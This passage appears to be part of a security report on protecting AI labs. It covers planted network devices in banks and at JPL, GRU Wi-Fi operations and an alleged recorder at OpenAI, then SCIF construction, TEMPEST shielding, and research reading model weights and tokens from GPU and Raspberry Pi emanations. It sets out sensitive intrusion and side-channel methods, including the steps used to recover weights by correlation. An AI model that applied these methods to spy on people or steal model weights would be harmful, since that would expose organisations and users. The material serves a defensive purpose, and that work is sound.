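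The devices were cheap laptops, Raspberry Pis (computers the size of a credit card) and Bash Bunnies, which look like USB sticks and are sold for testing security. The intruders connected to them through a mobile modem and searched the network for shared folders and for the computers that made payments. They guessed passwords or captured them from network traffic, then logged in to the payment computers and installed software that kept them connected. The losses came to tens of millions of dollars. Kaspersky does not say how long the devices were in place.

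Group-IB, another security company, describes a more recent case in *UNC2891* (2025). The security team of an Indonesian bank found a Raspberry Pi with a 4G modem connected to a network switch behind a cash machine. The switch, a box that joins a network's cables, led directly to the part of the network that served the cash machines. The device was probably in place for about five months, since it first tried to connect on 4 February 2024 and the bank called in Group-IB that July. American Banker describes the planned theft as foiled.

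The dated logins in Group-IB's reconstruction fall on only seven days between February and June. The intruders deleted logs, so there may have been more, but logins this infrequent give a monitoring team little to notice. Nobody established how the device got onto the network, because the intruders had turned off command logging on it.

Unplugging the device did not end the intrusion. One of the bank's computers kept trying to contact it, but the usual commands for listing running programs did not show which program was responsible. Group-IB's investigators recorded the computer's connections every second for ten minutes, then examined a copy of its memory and found two hidden backdoors. The computer had also been connecting to the bank's mail server, which the intruders had taken over.

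Kaspersky had already described Raspberry Pis with mobile modems inside banks, although Group-IB calls the tactic unprecedented. More unusually, Group-IB had investigated the same attackers at this bank in 2022 and found more than 30 compromised systems, with traces going back to November 2017. The attackers may have used the physical device to get back in after the bank had cleaned its systems, though Group-IB does not say so.

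### An unlisted computer at a NASA laboratory

A spy can use a device that someone else connected to the network. In April 2018 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which runs space missions for NASA, discovered that an intruder had been in its network for about ten months. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity Management and Oversight at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory* (2019) says the intruder had used an outside partner's account and had targeted an unauthorised Raspberry Pi. It does not say who connected the Pi, but an employee could easily have done so for an innocent reason.

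The intruder reached two of JPL's three main networks and took 23 files totaling about 500 megabytes. Two of the files held export-controlled information about a Mars mission.

JPL's rules allowed only registered and approved devices to connect to its network. The inspectors found that four of the 13 systems they checked were not properly recorded in the register of applications that outsiders could reach. Eight of the 11 administrators responsible kept their own spreadsheets and copied entries into the register from time to time. One said that the register's update function sometimes failed and that he later forgot to enter the device. The inspectors chose the 13 systems by judgement, so the proportion is weak evidence about JPL's whole network, which had 26,714 computers.

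### Wi-Fi from a parked car

Wi-Fi signals pass through walls, so an attacker may be able to reach an office network without planting anything. The best-documented attempt to do this was by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, against the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW was working on the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Britain.

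Four GRU officers arrived in the Netherlands on 10 April 2018, according to DutchNews.nl (2018), and worked from a Citroën parked outside the hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. The boot held equipment for intercepting and manipulating Wi-Fi traffic. Dutch military intelligence stopped them on 13 April and expelled them the same day. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's letter to parliament, *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018), says they were still preparing to break in. The ministry's shorter statement, *Russian cyber operation disrupted*, says British services helped.

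According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, which summarises an indictment, officers in Russia first tried to steal passwords by email. If that failed, or the stolen accounts did not give access to the right files, such a team travelled to the target. In September 2016 two officers went to Lausanne, where anti-doping officials were meeting. The next day they broke into a hotel's Wi-Fi, and through it into the laptop of a senior Canadian official. Colleagues then used the official's login details to enter the Canadian agency's network.

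The charges are accusations, but the equipment left behind in The Hague supports them. It held records of Wi-Fi connections at the Canadian official's hotel on the dates of that break-in, and of its use at a hotel in Malaysia.

The published accounts do not describe exactly how the equipment worked. One well-known method works like a fake cell tower. A laptop stores the names of networks it has joined, so an attacker can broadcast a familiar name with a stronger signal and wait for the laptop to connect. A company can prevent this on its own Wi-Fi by having each laptop check the network's digital certificate before sending any login details. Hotel Wi-Fi usually has no certificate to check, so a travelling researcher should use a company mobile connection or send all traffic through an encrypted tunnel to the company's network.

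### A recorder behind a television

In October 2026 US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings* (2026), staff had found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. Meetings there regularly covered unpublished research and product plans. The charge is unproven, and it is unclear from the accounts whether anyone else was involved.

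The device was a bug, meant to record speech, but it was built from the same kind of cheap, small computer as a drop device. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly planting $14 recording device* says the board has a microphone and Wi-Fi, so whoever planted it might have collected the recordings without touching it again. The television powered it. Kaspersky had warned of nearly the same arrangement after the bank cases, naming the USB port of a television in a lobby or waiting area as a likely hiding place.

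OpenAI concluded that the device had been there for two days. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* reports that a security sweep found it, a much better result than the embassy sweeps achieved. Security cameras had recorded the engineer near the room, which he was not authorized to enter. On 5 October a camera showed him going in and apparently looking behind the television. The same day, guards found a second, similar recorder in a bag he had left unattended.

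OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. What the recorder picked up is not public, and the company could not read the device's encrypted storage.

| Case | How the attacker got close | Time in place | Loss | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern European banks, 2017–2018 | Posed as a courier or job seeker | Not published | Tens of millions of dollars | Investigation of the thefts |
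| JPL, found in 2018 | Used an unauthorised device already on the network | About 10 months | 500 megabytes | JPL discovered the compromised account |
| Indonesian bank, 2024 | Unknown | About 5 months | Theft reportedly foiled | The bank's security team found the device |
| Hotel in Lausanne, 2016 (alleged) | Stayed near the target | Broke in a day after travelling | Login details, then access to a network in Canada | US charges, supported by equipment seized in 2018 |
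| OPCW, The Hague, 2018 | Parked next door | 3 days in the country | None | Dutch intelligence |
| OpenAI, 2026 (alleged) | Worked for the company | 2 days | Not public | A security sweep |

### Equipment that arrives already altered

An attacker can avoid smuggling a device into a building by planting it in equipment the target has ordered. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA document from 2010, leaked by Edward Snowden. It describes how staff intercepted shipments of network equipment on the way to targets abroad, installed implants at a secret location, repacked the boxes and sent them on. One implant took several months to contact the agency. Soviet technicians had used the same method on the embassy's typewriters, but network equipment carries a whole organisation's traffic. The document is strong evidence that the NSA did this, because the agency wrote it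 for its own staff, but it doesn't show how often.

The evidence for a claim about China is much weaker. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached nearly 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. All three companies firmly denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Bloomberg stood by its anonymous sources, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board, which investigators could have X-rayed as the NSA did with the typewriters.

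The idea is still technically plausible. Many servers contain a *management controller*, a small separate computer that lets administrators control the machine remotely even when it is switched off. An implant that took over this controller could change what the server runs. It would also need a connection to the outside, and a server has no mobile modem unless someone adds one. Keeping management controllers on a separate network with no path to the internet removes the easiest route, even if the board has been tampered with.

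### Who can plant one, and how long it takes

Plugging a small computer into a free socket takes a few seconds. Hiding it takes longer, but far less than the half hour engineers estimated for bugging a typewriter. Finding the right room may take the most work. Prosecutors say the OpenAI engineer first used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their calendars and the locations of executives.

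Cleaners are alone in offices at night, and the false janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank took advantage of this. Service technicians have a reason to open cabinets and carry small boxes with cables. A visitor can usually reach only the reception area and a meeting room. Network sockets in those rooms should connect only to the internet, because an intruder gains little from reaching only a guest network.

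An escort can stop a visitor from plugging in a device if the escort watches the visitor's hands and knows what a normal repair looks like. Escorts do nothing to stop employees. Locks and door records help more against employees, as do cameras pointed at the doors of sensitive rooms, if someone reviews the footage. OpenAI's camera footage became useful after staff had found the recorder.

### Refusing unknown devices

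A network can refuse to serve a device it does not recognise. The usual standard for this, 802.1X, works in three steps.

1. Someone plugs a device into a socket. The switch at the other end of the cable accepts only a request to log in and blocks everything else.
2. The device proves that it holds a certificate, a digital credential that the company installs on its own machines.
3. A central server checks the proof and tells the switch to open the connection.

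The Indonesian bank's network assigned the Raspberry Pi three different addresses. If the network had required certificates at that switch, it probably wouldn't have assigned the device any. JPL's written rules required registration, but the unauthorised computer still got onto the network.

Printers, cameras and old equipment often cannot log in this way, so administrators exempt them and recognise them by their hardware address. The device itself reports this address, so an intruder's device can report the same one. Every exempted socket is therefore a weak point and should give access only to the one or two servers that the printer or camera needs.

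A second gap in basic 802.1X is that the switch checks a computer when it connects, but not each message that follows. A device sitting on the cable between a genuine computer and the socket can wait for the computer to log in and then read or add traffic. A scheme called MACsec closes this gap. The computer and the switch agree on a key at login and use it to encrypt and sign every message between them. The device in the middle then sees only unreadable data, and the switch discards any traffic the device adds. MACsec would also defeat the reflecting implant that Granier and colleagues put in an Ethernet cable. Both ends must support it, and it does not protect against an implant inside the computer or the switch, where the data is readable.

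Neither measure stops a device that plugs into a computer's USB port. A Bash Bunny needs no network socket because it works through a computer that has already logged in. Kaspersky found that some of the banks' intruders had devices that appeared as a flash drive or a keyboard. Administrators can block flash drives fairly easily, but a computer has to accept keyboards. They can allow only approved keyboard models, although a fake keyboard may identify itself as one of them. They can also physically block spare ports.

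### Finding one that is already there

Sergey Golovanov of Kaspersky told Dark Reading that criminals can connect this way "leaving no trace and no logs in networking gear". Whether the connection is logged depends partly on the network's owner. Most business switches can record when a socket comes into use and which hardware address appeared there, but somebody has to turn the recording on and compare it with a list of what should be connected. The JPL case shows how quickly a list kept by hand goes out of date. The continuous scans that the RAND study recommends at ISL4 are more reliable, though a device that only listens may not answer them.

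The intruder's activity is often easier to spot. A device searching the network has to contact many machines, and a supposed printer that tries to log in to a code server is suspicious whatever its address. If a lab divides its network into separate parts with strict rules between them, the intruder can reach fewer machines and staff have more refused connections to notice. Loose rules are a weaker barrier. In the bank cases, a firewall blocked traffic in one direction but allowed it in the other, and the intruders used the open direction.

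A mobile modem also has to transmit, and radio monitoring can detect that. Tom's Hardware's *Engineer used 360-degree cam hidden in bag of snacks* reports that a security team traced an engineer through his camera's wireless signals. He was allegedly trying to steal a memory-chip manufacturing process for China. In an ordinary office, one more modem is hard to pick out among a few hundred staff phones, particularly if it transmits for only a few minutes a month. Radio monitoring is much more useful where staff have to leave their phones in lockers, because any mobile signal there justifies a search.

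Finding planted devices also requires a physical search. An inspector can photograph each network cabinet when it is known to be clean, compare it with the photographs later, and trace any cable that doesn't match. The search should include the backs of televisions, the undersides of conference tables, and the small cabinets in corridors and car parks, which staff tend to forget because nobody works there. It will not find an altered component inside a genuine switch. To detect one, the owner has to compare the switch's hardware and built-in software with a trusted copy.

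A search team that finds a device should investigate further rather than just remove it, because the intruder may already have other ways in, as the one at the Indonesian bank did. Investigators need to copy the device's storage and memory, check the computers it contacted, and then keep watching for machines that still try to reach it.

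## How are rooms and equipment protected, and at what cost?

Planted devices are easier to search for in a room that few strangers can enter, and the search matters less if speech and radio signals can't get out. The US government builds such rooms, called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), for its most secret intelligence. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets uniform requirements for them in its directive *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), usually known as ICD 705. The requirements are uniform partly so that one agency can use a room that another has approved. The building details are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021).

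### A closed box

The perimeter of a SCIF includes its walls, floor, ceiling, doors, windows and every hole for a pipe, duct or cable. In many offices, partition walls stop at a suspended ceiling, so sound passes over them and an intruder can climb across. SCIF walls must run from the structural floor to the structural ceiling.

The standard wall has two layers of plasterboard on the inside and one on the outside, each about 16 mm thick. Between the inside and outside layers are metal or wooden studs and about 9 cm of sound-absorbing material. Builders stagger the joints in the two inner layers so that no crack runs straight through, and they seal the top and bottom edges. If staff leave secret papers out overnight and the building has no other layer of security, such as a fenced compound, builders add steel mesh or plywood to slow a break-in.

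The room has one main door, with a government-approved combination lock and a closer that pulls it shut. It should have few or no windows, and any it has must not open. Telephone and data cables should come in through a single opening, and staff have to account for each one. They remove unused wires or, if they can't, strip them, bind them together and earth them, because a forgotten wire can carry signals out of the room.

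A fire-alarm loudspeaker needs similar care because it can work in reverse as a microphone. Sound moves its cone, which moves a coil past a magnet and sends a weak electrical copy of the conversation back along the wire. An amplifier that passes signals only into the room prevents this.

Alarms protect the room whenever it is empty. Guards have 15 minutes to respond if the secret material is locked in safes, and five minutes if it is left out in a building with no other layer of security. Each alarm zone may produce no more than one false alarm in 30 days. Frequent false alarms would probably make guards respond more slowly.

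### Controlling builders and materials

Before anyone signs a building contract, the site's security manager must write a plan to keep the construction work secure, and the official who approves the room must accept it. In the United States, American companies should do the work using citizens or permanent residents, though the official can allow others with extra precautions.

The rules abroad are much stricter, and they address the weaknesses the Soviet Union exploited in the new Moscow embassy. In countries where the technical threat is high, Americans with top secret clearance do the finishing work, such as closing up walls and painting, which would conceal anything a worker had hidden in a wall. From the start of construction, trained observers watch any workers without clearance.

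Buyers may use local shops for materials that inspectors can't check, but only if they choose the items at random from stock on the shelf. They typically pick among three or more suppliers, give no notice and don't mention a SCIF. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center also warns them against returning to the same supplier, since a foreign intelligence service could notice the habit. If an escort loses sight of the materials on the way to the site, nobody may use them in the SCIF.

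An accrediting official approves the design before construction and inspects the finished room before anyone uses it. Officials then review the room at least every five years, and its security officer inspects it annually. The accrediting official must also check prefabricated rooms, whatever their makers claim.

### How much sound a wall stops

Builders rate a wall's resistance to sound by its *sound transmission class* (STC), which is roughly the number of decibels the wall takes off a sound at speech frequencies. Normal speech is about 60 dB at one metre, so a wall rated STC 50 leaves about 10 dB on the far side. The background noise in a quiet corridor is about 30 dB, so a person standing there cannot hear the speech.

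SCIFs where people discuss secrets need at least STC 45. At that rating, people outside can faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. Rooms with amplified sound, such as those for video calls, need STC 50. The table shows why, assuming a call on a loudspeaker is 75 dB. The last column includes the effect of a 1 cm gap under a door.

| Sound in the room | Outside an STC 45 wall | Outside an STC 50 wall | Outside an STC 50 wall with a gap under the door |
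|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speech, 60 dB | 15 dB | 10 dB | 27 dB |
| Call on a loudspeaker, 75 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 42 dB |

A gap under a door weakens soundproofing so much because a wall rated STC 50 lets through only one part in 100,000 of the sound energy that strikes it, while an open gap lets through all of it. A 20-square-metre wall with that rating passes as much sound as a hole of 0.0002 square metres. A gap 1 cm high under a door one metre wide has an area of 0.01 square metres, 50 times as large, and lowers the rating of the whole wall from 50 to about 33.

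Even with the gap sealed, a door of two square metres rated STC 30 would limit the same wall to about STC 40. SCIF doors are therefore solid wood or steel, and where possible they open into a small lobby with a second door to block the sound. A bare metal duct is another weak point because it carries voices. The specification shows a duct with a bend and a sound-absorbing lining, so that voices lose energy each time they bounce off the sides.

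### Where the single number misleads

To rate a wall's sound transmission class (STC), laboratories measure how much it reduces sound at 16 frequencies from 125 to 4,000 Hz and fit a standard curve to the results. The curve requires 16 dB less reduction at 125 Hz than at 500 Hz, and the wall may fall up to 8 dB short of the curve at any one frequency. A wall rated STC 50 may therefore reduce sound by only 26 dB at 125 Hz (50 − 16 − 8). Frequencies below 125 Hz don't count toward the rating, although the basic pitch of many men's voices is lower than that.

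Two walls with the same rating can perform quite differently at low pitch. This matters less for speech, because consonants lie at higher frequencies, where walls block sound best. Someone in the next room might hear a murmur and learn that a meeting is going on, and perhaps how many people are talking. A buyer who wants to know more should ask for the full set of measurements.

A more serious limit is that the SCIF sound rules are meant to prevent accidental overhearing. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, they are "not intended to protect against deliberate technical interception". An eavesdropper can fix a sensor to the far side of the wall, where it picks up the wall's vibration and is less affected by corridor noise. But people say each sentence only once, so the eavesdropper can't average out the noise as they could with a computer screen's repeating signal.

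Masking makes this attack harder by adding noise through vibrating devices on the walls, doors, windows and ducts. Staff turn up the volume until a person listening outside can no longer understand the conversation. The specification accepts a compact disc player as the noise source, which is enough against a passer-by, but random noise is safer against a determined eavesdropper. Controlling the rooms on the other side of the walls also keeps eavesdroppers farther away, and the specification accepts this distance as a substitute for soundproofing.

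### Distance, shielding, filtering and masking

During the Second World War, engineers at Bell Telephone proposed shielding, filtering and masking against leaking signals, and the US Army added a fourth measure, keeping eavesdroppers at a distance. In the 1950s American engineers tried to remove the signal at its source. The 1972 NSA article describes a system of ten balanced wires that would have made every character radiate the same signal, but nobody could keep the wires in balance. Engineers tried replacing electrical parts with hydraulic ones, but gave that up too.

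*Distance* weakens the signal, so NATO countries match equipment to sites by how close an eavesdropper could get. They use that distance to decide which of three levels to test equipment to and which zone to assign a site.

| Closest approach of the eavesdropper | Equipment level | Site zone | Signal loss compared with 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 m, as in the next room | A | 0 | none |
| About 20 m | B | 1 | 26 dB |
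| About 100 m | C | 2 | 40 dB |

The losses are for open space, and thick walls can replace some of the distance. An organisation that controls 100 metres of land around a building can therefore buy equipment with less protection than one that shares a wall with strangers. The emission limits for each level are secret. American officials use the term *inspectable space* for the area around a machine where spying on its signals is impractical, or where they have authority to find and remove a receiver.

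*Shielding* puts metal between the machine and the eavesdropper. If it weakens the signal by 40 dB, it does as much as moving the eavesdropper from one metre away to 100. The difficulty is the openings. A slot in a metal sheet leaks almost freely once it is half a wavelength long, and for shorter slots the protection is roughly

20 × log₁₀(λ / 2L) decibels,

where λ is the wavelength and L the length of the slot. At one billion hertz the wavelength is 30 cm, so a 15 cm slot gives no protection and a 1.5 cm slot gives about 20 dB. An otherwise excellent metal room with one poor door seal is thus little better than a poor one. Shielded doors have springy metal strips around the edge to close such gaps, and air comes in through bundles of metal tubes too narrow for the radio waves.

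Designers work to two different standards of shielding. SCIF builders can put metal foil between the layers of an ordinary wall. Enclosures that meet NSA specification 94-106 weaken most radio signals by about 100 dB, or 100,000 times, which takes a purpose-built metal room. Clients mix up the two, according to In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, which reports growing confusion over what a SCIF has to achieve. A client who asks for the wrong one may pay for a metal room the site doesn't need, or get foil when the site needs a metal room.

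*Filtering* blocks signals that would otherwise leave along wires. A power-line filter lets through the slowly alternating mains current and blocks the fast pulses from the machines. Optical fibre avoids the problem because it carries no electric current. Metal pipes can carry signals too, so builders may earth them or insert a section that doesn't conduct.

*Masking* covers the signal with radio noise, but it is a weak defence for screens because an eavesdropper can average repeated frames. If the noise is ten times as strong as the signal, averaging 100 frames makes the two equally strong, which takes less than two seconds at 60 frames a second. With noise 100 times as strong, it would take nearly three minutes, if the screen didn't change. Strong noise can also disturb other people's radio services, which regulators forbid.

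### Red and black wiring

Engineers call cables and machines that carry unencrypted secrets *red*, and all others, including those that carry encrypted traffic, *black*. They keep the two apart because a changing current in one cable induces a faint copy of itself in a nearby cable. A black cable usually leaves the building, so it can carry the copy far beyond any wall or shield.

Even a modest gap between red and black cables helps a great deal, because the near field fades quickly with distance. Separate metal conduits and filtered power supplies reduce the leak further. Encryption equipment needs the most careful design because it has to connect to both sets of cables. In a SCIF, ordinary telephones must also be physically isolated from the secret systems.

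An official called a *certified TEMPEST technical authority* reviews the plans for each SCIF and recommends which of these measures it needs. Builders generally install radio shielding when the room has electronic equipment and the signals would still be too strong at the edge of the inspectable space. A SCIF in the middle of a large military base may therefore have no foil in its walls.

### What a search can find

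TSCM inspectors look for hidden devices and for weaknesses that would help an eavesdropper, according to Granite Island Group, a specialist firm. They combine several methods because no single method detects everything.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Radio receiver or spectrum analyser | A device that is transmitting | One that is switched off, only records, or sends short bursts |
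| Non-linear detector | Electronic components, even when switched off | Components with good filters, or a bug that has none, like the one in the carved seal |
| Thermal camera | The warmth of a running device | One that is off, uses very little power, or sits deep in a wall |
| X-ray | Altered parts inside an object | Changes that look normal, if there is no image of a clean one to compare |
| Tests on telephone, power and network wiring | Extra connections and unexpected signals | A device that uses no wires |
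| Search by hand | Objects out of place, fresh paint, unexplained cables | Anything inside the structure or inside a familiar machine |

Inspectors can't find a switched-off recorder with a radio receiver or thermal camera, so they rely on a non-linear detector, X-rays and patient searching. The non-linear detector also responds to ordinary office equipment, so they have to remove that equipment or examine each item another way.

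How often a team searches matters as much as how well. If a lab has its rooms searched every 90 days and each search has an even chance of finding a given bug, a bug planted on a random day would stay in place for 135 days on average. Weekly searches of the same quality would cut that to about ten days. Few organisations could afford a full inspection every week, but a guard or employee who knows the room can look behind the television and under the table in minutes.

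The best public evidence on what searches find comes from the Joint Security Commission (1994), which reported to the US defence secretary and the director of the CIA on making security simpler and cheaper. Its chapter *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security* cites a classified study of 40 years of searches inside the United States. Initial and routine inspections found few bugs, though they occasionally found a hazard, such as a two-way intercom into a secure area. They found little where access controls were good.

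The commission recommended ending routine searches inside the country and concentrating on posts abroad, where most known attacks had taken place. It took the lack of finds at home as a sign that the threat there was small. That inference was risky, because the bugs in Moscow had long survived repeated searches. It is better evidence that American teams found more abroad than at home using similar methods. But domestic searches can still be useful to a company whose threats include its own staff. In 2026, OpenAI found a recorder in its own conference room, allegedly planted by an employee.

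### What a secure room costs

Public figures for construction costs come from the trade press, not from auditors. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* puts the average at $350 to $1,000 a square foot. At that rate, a 400-square-foot (37-square-metre) meeting room would cost $140,000 to $400,000, and a 10,000-square-foot floor would cost $3.5 million to $10 million. The article doesn't show how much of the range is due to shielding, and the figures are too rough for a budget.

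Reliable figures for construction time are even scarcer. An ordinary renovation takes longer when it needs a security plan approved before the contract, cleared workers and a final inspection. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which borrows the ICD 705 rules, lists facility construction among the measures that an organisation has to plan years in advance.

Protecting rooms and equipment continues to take time and money after the initial work is done. One contractor told the Joint Security Commission that it had gone through 26 inspections in ten months of 1993, with inspectors on site for 99 of 210 working days. Another estimated that new locks for its existing security containers would cost more than $7.3 million. Intelligence agencies usually let a second programme share an approved SCIF within two or three days, but for some military programmes the same permission took four to six months.

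Secure rooms are also less pleasant for staff, who work without windows or their own phones. In *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, Bonham and Brown argue that designers can make rooms both highly secure and pleasant to work in. Organisations that have to compete for staff have an extra reason to attempt this.

### Were the TEMPEST measures worth it?

For years the US government spent heavily on protection against emanations with little check on whether each site needed it. GAO's *DOD Tempest Protection* (1986), a review by Congress's auditors, described the measures as very costly. The armed forces interpreted the policy differently and sometimes bought protection without determining whether they needed it. They and their contractors also sometimes processed secrets with no TEMPEST evaluation, so some sites may have had too little protection while others had too much.

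In 1991 the CIA's inspector general called for a review of TEMPEST requirements inside the United States. The review suggested that the government had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a weakness that spies were very unlikely to exploit. In 1994 the Joint Security Commission reported that computers with TEMPEST protection normally cost twice as much as ordinary ones. It also reported that one aerospace company's renovation rose from $1.5 million to $3 million because two secret American programmes insisted on separate areas and TEMPEST protection, which kept them from detecting each other's signals.

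Critics thought a foreign government was unlikely to risk such an operation on American soil. The operation would need great expertise, a position close to the target and a lot of time. The commission also noted that most past leaks had come from insiders with authorised access, whom shielding would not stop.

Some agencies defended the spending because they believed the measures discouraged attempts and expected advances in technology to make the attacks easier. Deterrence is hard to test because a spy who decides against an attack leaves no evidence. The prediction about technology has held up better, since researchers have now read flat screens with cheap radios. But public evidence that anyone has used these methods against an American office is still lacking, so the agencies have not shown that the threat at home was large.

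The commission sided mostly with the critics. It recommended using TEMPEST measures inside the United States only in response to specific evidence of a threat and with approval from the agency's most senior official. It wanted to keep an active programme abroad and occasional spot checks at home.

The later SCIF rules tie protection to the site, though they do not go that far. The accrediting official weighs the threat, the room's weaknesses, the likelihood of an attack and its consequences. Exceeding a standard requires a formal waiver, just as falling short of one does, so an official can no longer add expensive protection simply to be safe.

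### Back towards shielding every room

Policy has moved towards more shielding since 2022. In November of that year the Defense Intelligence Agency ordered radio shielding on the floors, ceilings, walls, windows and doors of all its SCIFs, old and new. Four days later it withdrew the order but advised planners to allow for shielding in future rooms, according to Chance in *An Adamo security expert explains what the DIA RF memo says*.

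In January 2025 the director of national intelligence required all SCIFs in the United States to meet the ICD 705 requirements by the end of 2028, saying the threat had grown substantially, according to the Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) wrote that the new rules require radio shielding to be built into the structure of the room, and that many existing SCIFs, perhaps most, would need a complete rebuild. On 4 May 2026, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center dropped the requirement for a formal compliance plan. The property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield cautions that stricter security is still expected.

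These accounts come from firms and a trade association whose members or clients build, sell or lease secure rooms, so they have reasons to stress the need for upgrades. None includes public evidence of new attacks, though the government may be keeping such evidence secret. The advice to allow for shielding in a new room is sound even if the threat is uncertain, because foil costs little while a wall is open and adding it later means taking the wall apart.

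## Which of these methods threaten an AI compute site?

A data centre hall has far more wall to shield than a meeting room, and nobody holds research meetings in one. The secrets there are inside the computers, mostly in *accelerators*, the specialised chips (usually graphics processors, or GPUs) that train and run AI models. What a nearby spy could learn depends on what these chips leak and how far the leak travels.

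| What a thief could take | Rough size | Use to the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | Running and adapting the model without paying to train it |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | Opening an encrypted copy of the weights |
| The model's design | A few pages | Improving other models, if the thief has chips and data |
| Prompts and outputs | A few kilobytes per exchange | Learning users' secrets, or training an imitation |

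Developers sometimes still keep model weights on their own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights. The data centre therefore isn't always the easiest place to find the weights.

A lab can encrypt weights on its drives and on the cables between machines, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. *Confidential computing* keeps data encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the processor that other software on the machine cannot read. But according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, commercial versions are not designed to stop physical attacks, so they don't protect against a spy who measures the chip itself.

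### Reading weights from a chip at close range

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) placed a probe directly over the bare chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer board running a two-layer image network. They recovered all 288 weights of the network's first layer, using a technique that codebreakers developed for stealing encryption keys.

1. The attacker feeds the chip known inputs and records its radiation each time.
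2. The chip multiplies each input by a secret weight and stores the result as a pattern of ones and zeros. Changing more of those bits takes more energy, so the radiation is slightly stronger.
3. For every value the weight could have, the attacker calculates how many bits would change with each input. A weight stored in 8 bits has only 256 possible values.
4. The value whose predictions best match the recordings is probably the right one.

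Suppose the input is 3 and the attacker is comparing the guesses 4 and 5. Multiplying would give 12 or 15, which are 1100 and 1111 in binary. If the storage started at zero, storing 12 would change two bits and storing 15 would change four. A single recording is far too noisy to show the difference, but many thousands together can show it.

GPUs do many multiplications at once, which usually helps to hide any one of them. Horvath and colleagues added up the predicted effects of 16 simultaneous multiplications that used the same weight. Their attack needed at most a few hundred thousand recordings for a typical weight, while earlier work on a similar board needed millions. When they also combined three moments at which the chip used the same weight, they needed only about 10,000 recordings in one example.

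A trillion-parameter model has about 3.5 billion times as many weights as that layer. The researchers also made their task easier by setting three of every four inputs to zero, so each result depended on a single weight. An attacker can't do this with a language model, which converts words into fixed lists of numbers before the first multiplication.

The probe also has to sit close to the silicon, and data centre chips have cooling equipment on top of them. Horvath and colleagues warn that removing the heat sink from a large consumer GPU can damage it or make it overheat and shut down. In a monitored hall, a technician would probably come to the rack if a chip stopped working.

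### One metre away, through glass

The same team then tried using an antenna at a distance, without modifying the target, an RTX 4090 (a powerful gaming GPU) running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with public weights. They detected radiation that varied with the model's weights, both at 25 cm and at 100 cm through a pane of glass.

Detecting a leak is much easier than reading a weight from it. For their test of extraction at 100 cm, the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights in a calculation and needed only the eighth, which left 5,106 possible values. They tried this on one weight in each of three parts of the model, using 2 million recordings. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

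Without the seven known weights, the attacker would have to search up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, about 18 trillion, for each weight. Even that figure applies only if the attacker can hold part of the calculation constant, which is hard to do with a language model. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the leak is "not yet practical".

They suggest that models a company has adapted from a public one are easier targets, because a common method of adaptation changes only a small share of the weights, which leaves the attacker far fewer to recover. This doesn't help the attacker against a lab that keeps its whole model secret.

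The antenna did easily pick up some facts about the model's activity. Each token (a word or part of a word) takes one pass through the model, and the researchers could count the passes in the signal. They could also see that the GPU took longer when it handled more requests together in a batch. A model's design is a small enough amount of information to leak this way. Horvath and colleagues cite work from 2022 that inferred the design of neural networks from a GPU's radiation at a distance.

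### Was that the far field?

Engineers often calculate where the far field begins with the formula

R = 2D² / λ,

where D is the largest dimension of the source and λ is the wavelength. The GPU's chip is about 2.5 cm across and the wavelength was about 12 cm, so R is about 1 cm. By that measure an antenna at 100 cm is well into the far field.

The formula gives the distance beyond which waves from an antenna's edge and centre arrive nearly in step. It is meant for antennas that are large compared with the wavelength. For a very small source it gives a distance close to zero, which wrongly implies that there is almost no near field. For a small chip, a better boundary is a sixth of a wavelength, or 2 cm here.

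Horvath and colleagues also doubt that the chip itself radiates the signal. The signal may spread along the circuit board and cables, which make better antennas. If a 30 cm graphics card radiated as a whole, the formula would put the edge of the near field at 150 cm, and the antenna at 100 cm would still have been inside it. The signal leaks through the glass either way, but it may not fade in a simple way from 25 cm outwards.

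### Words from a small computer

In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) targeted the text a model processes instead of its weights. They ran a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a Raspberry Pi 5, with a probe under the circuit board next to the processor. People run models on such devices partly to keep their data away from cloud companies.

The researchers first recorded the computer producing 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression", more than 2,400 times each. Software trained on most of these recordings identified the word in new ones 97.2 per cent of the time.

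To go beyond 50 words, the researchers used the recordings to estimate the model's *hidden state*, a list of 2,048 numbers from which the model calculates its next token. An attacker could also convert the hidden state to a token, because the weights for that step are public. For 25 words missing from the training data, the method never ranked the right token first, but it ranked it in the top 100 of about 128,000 tokens 67 per cent of the time. That is enough to suggest the subject of a conversation, but not to read it.

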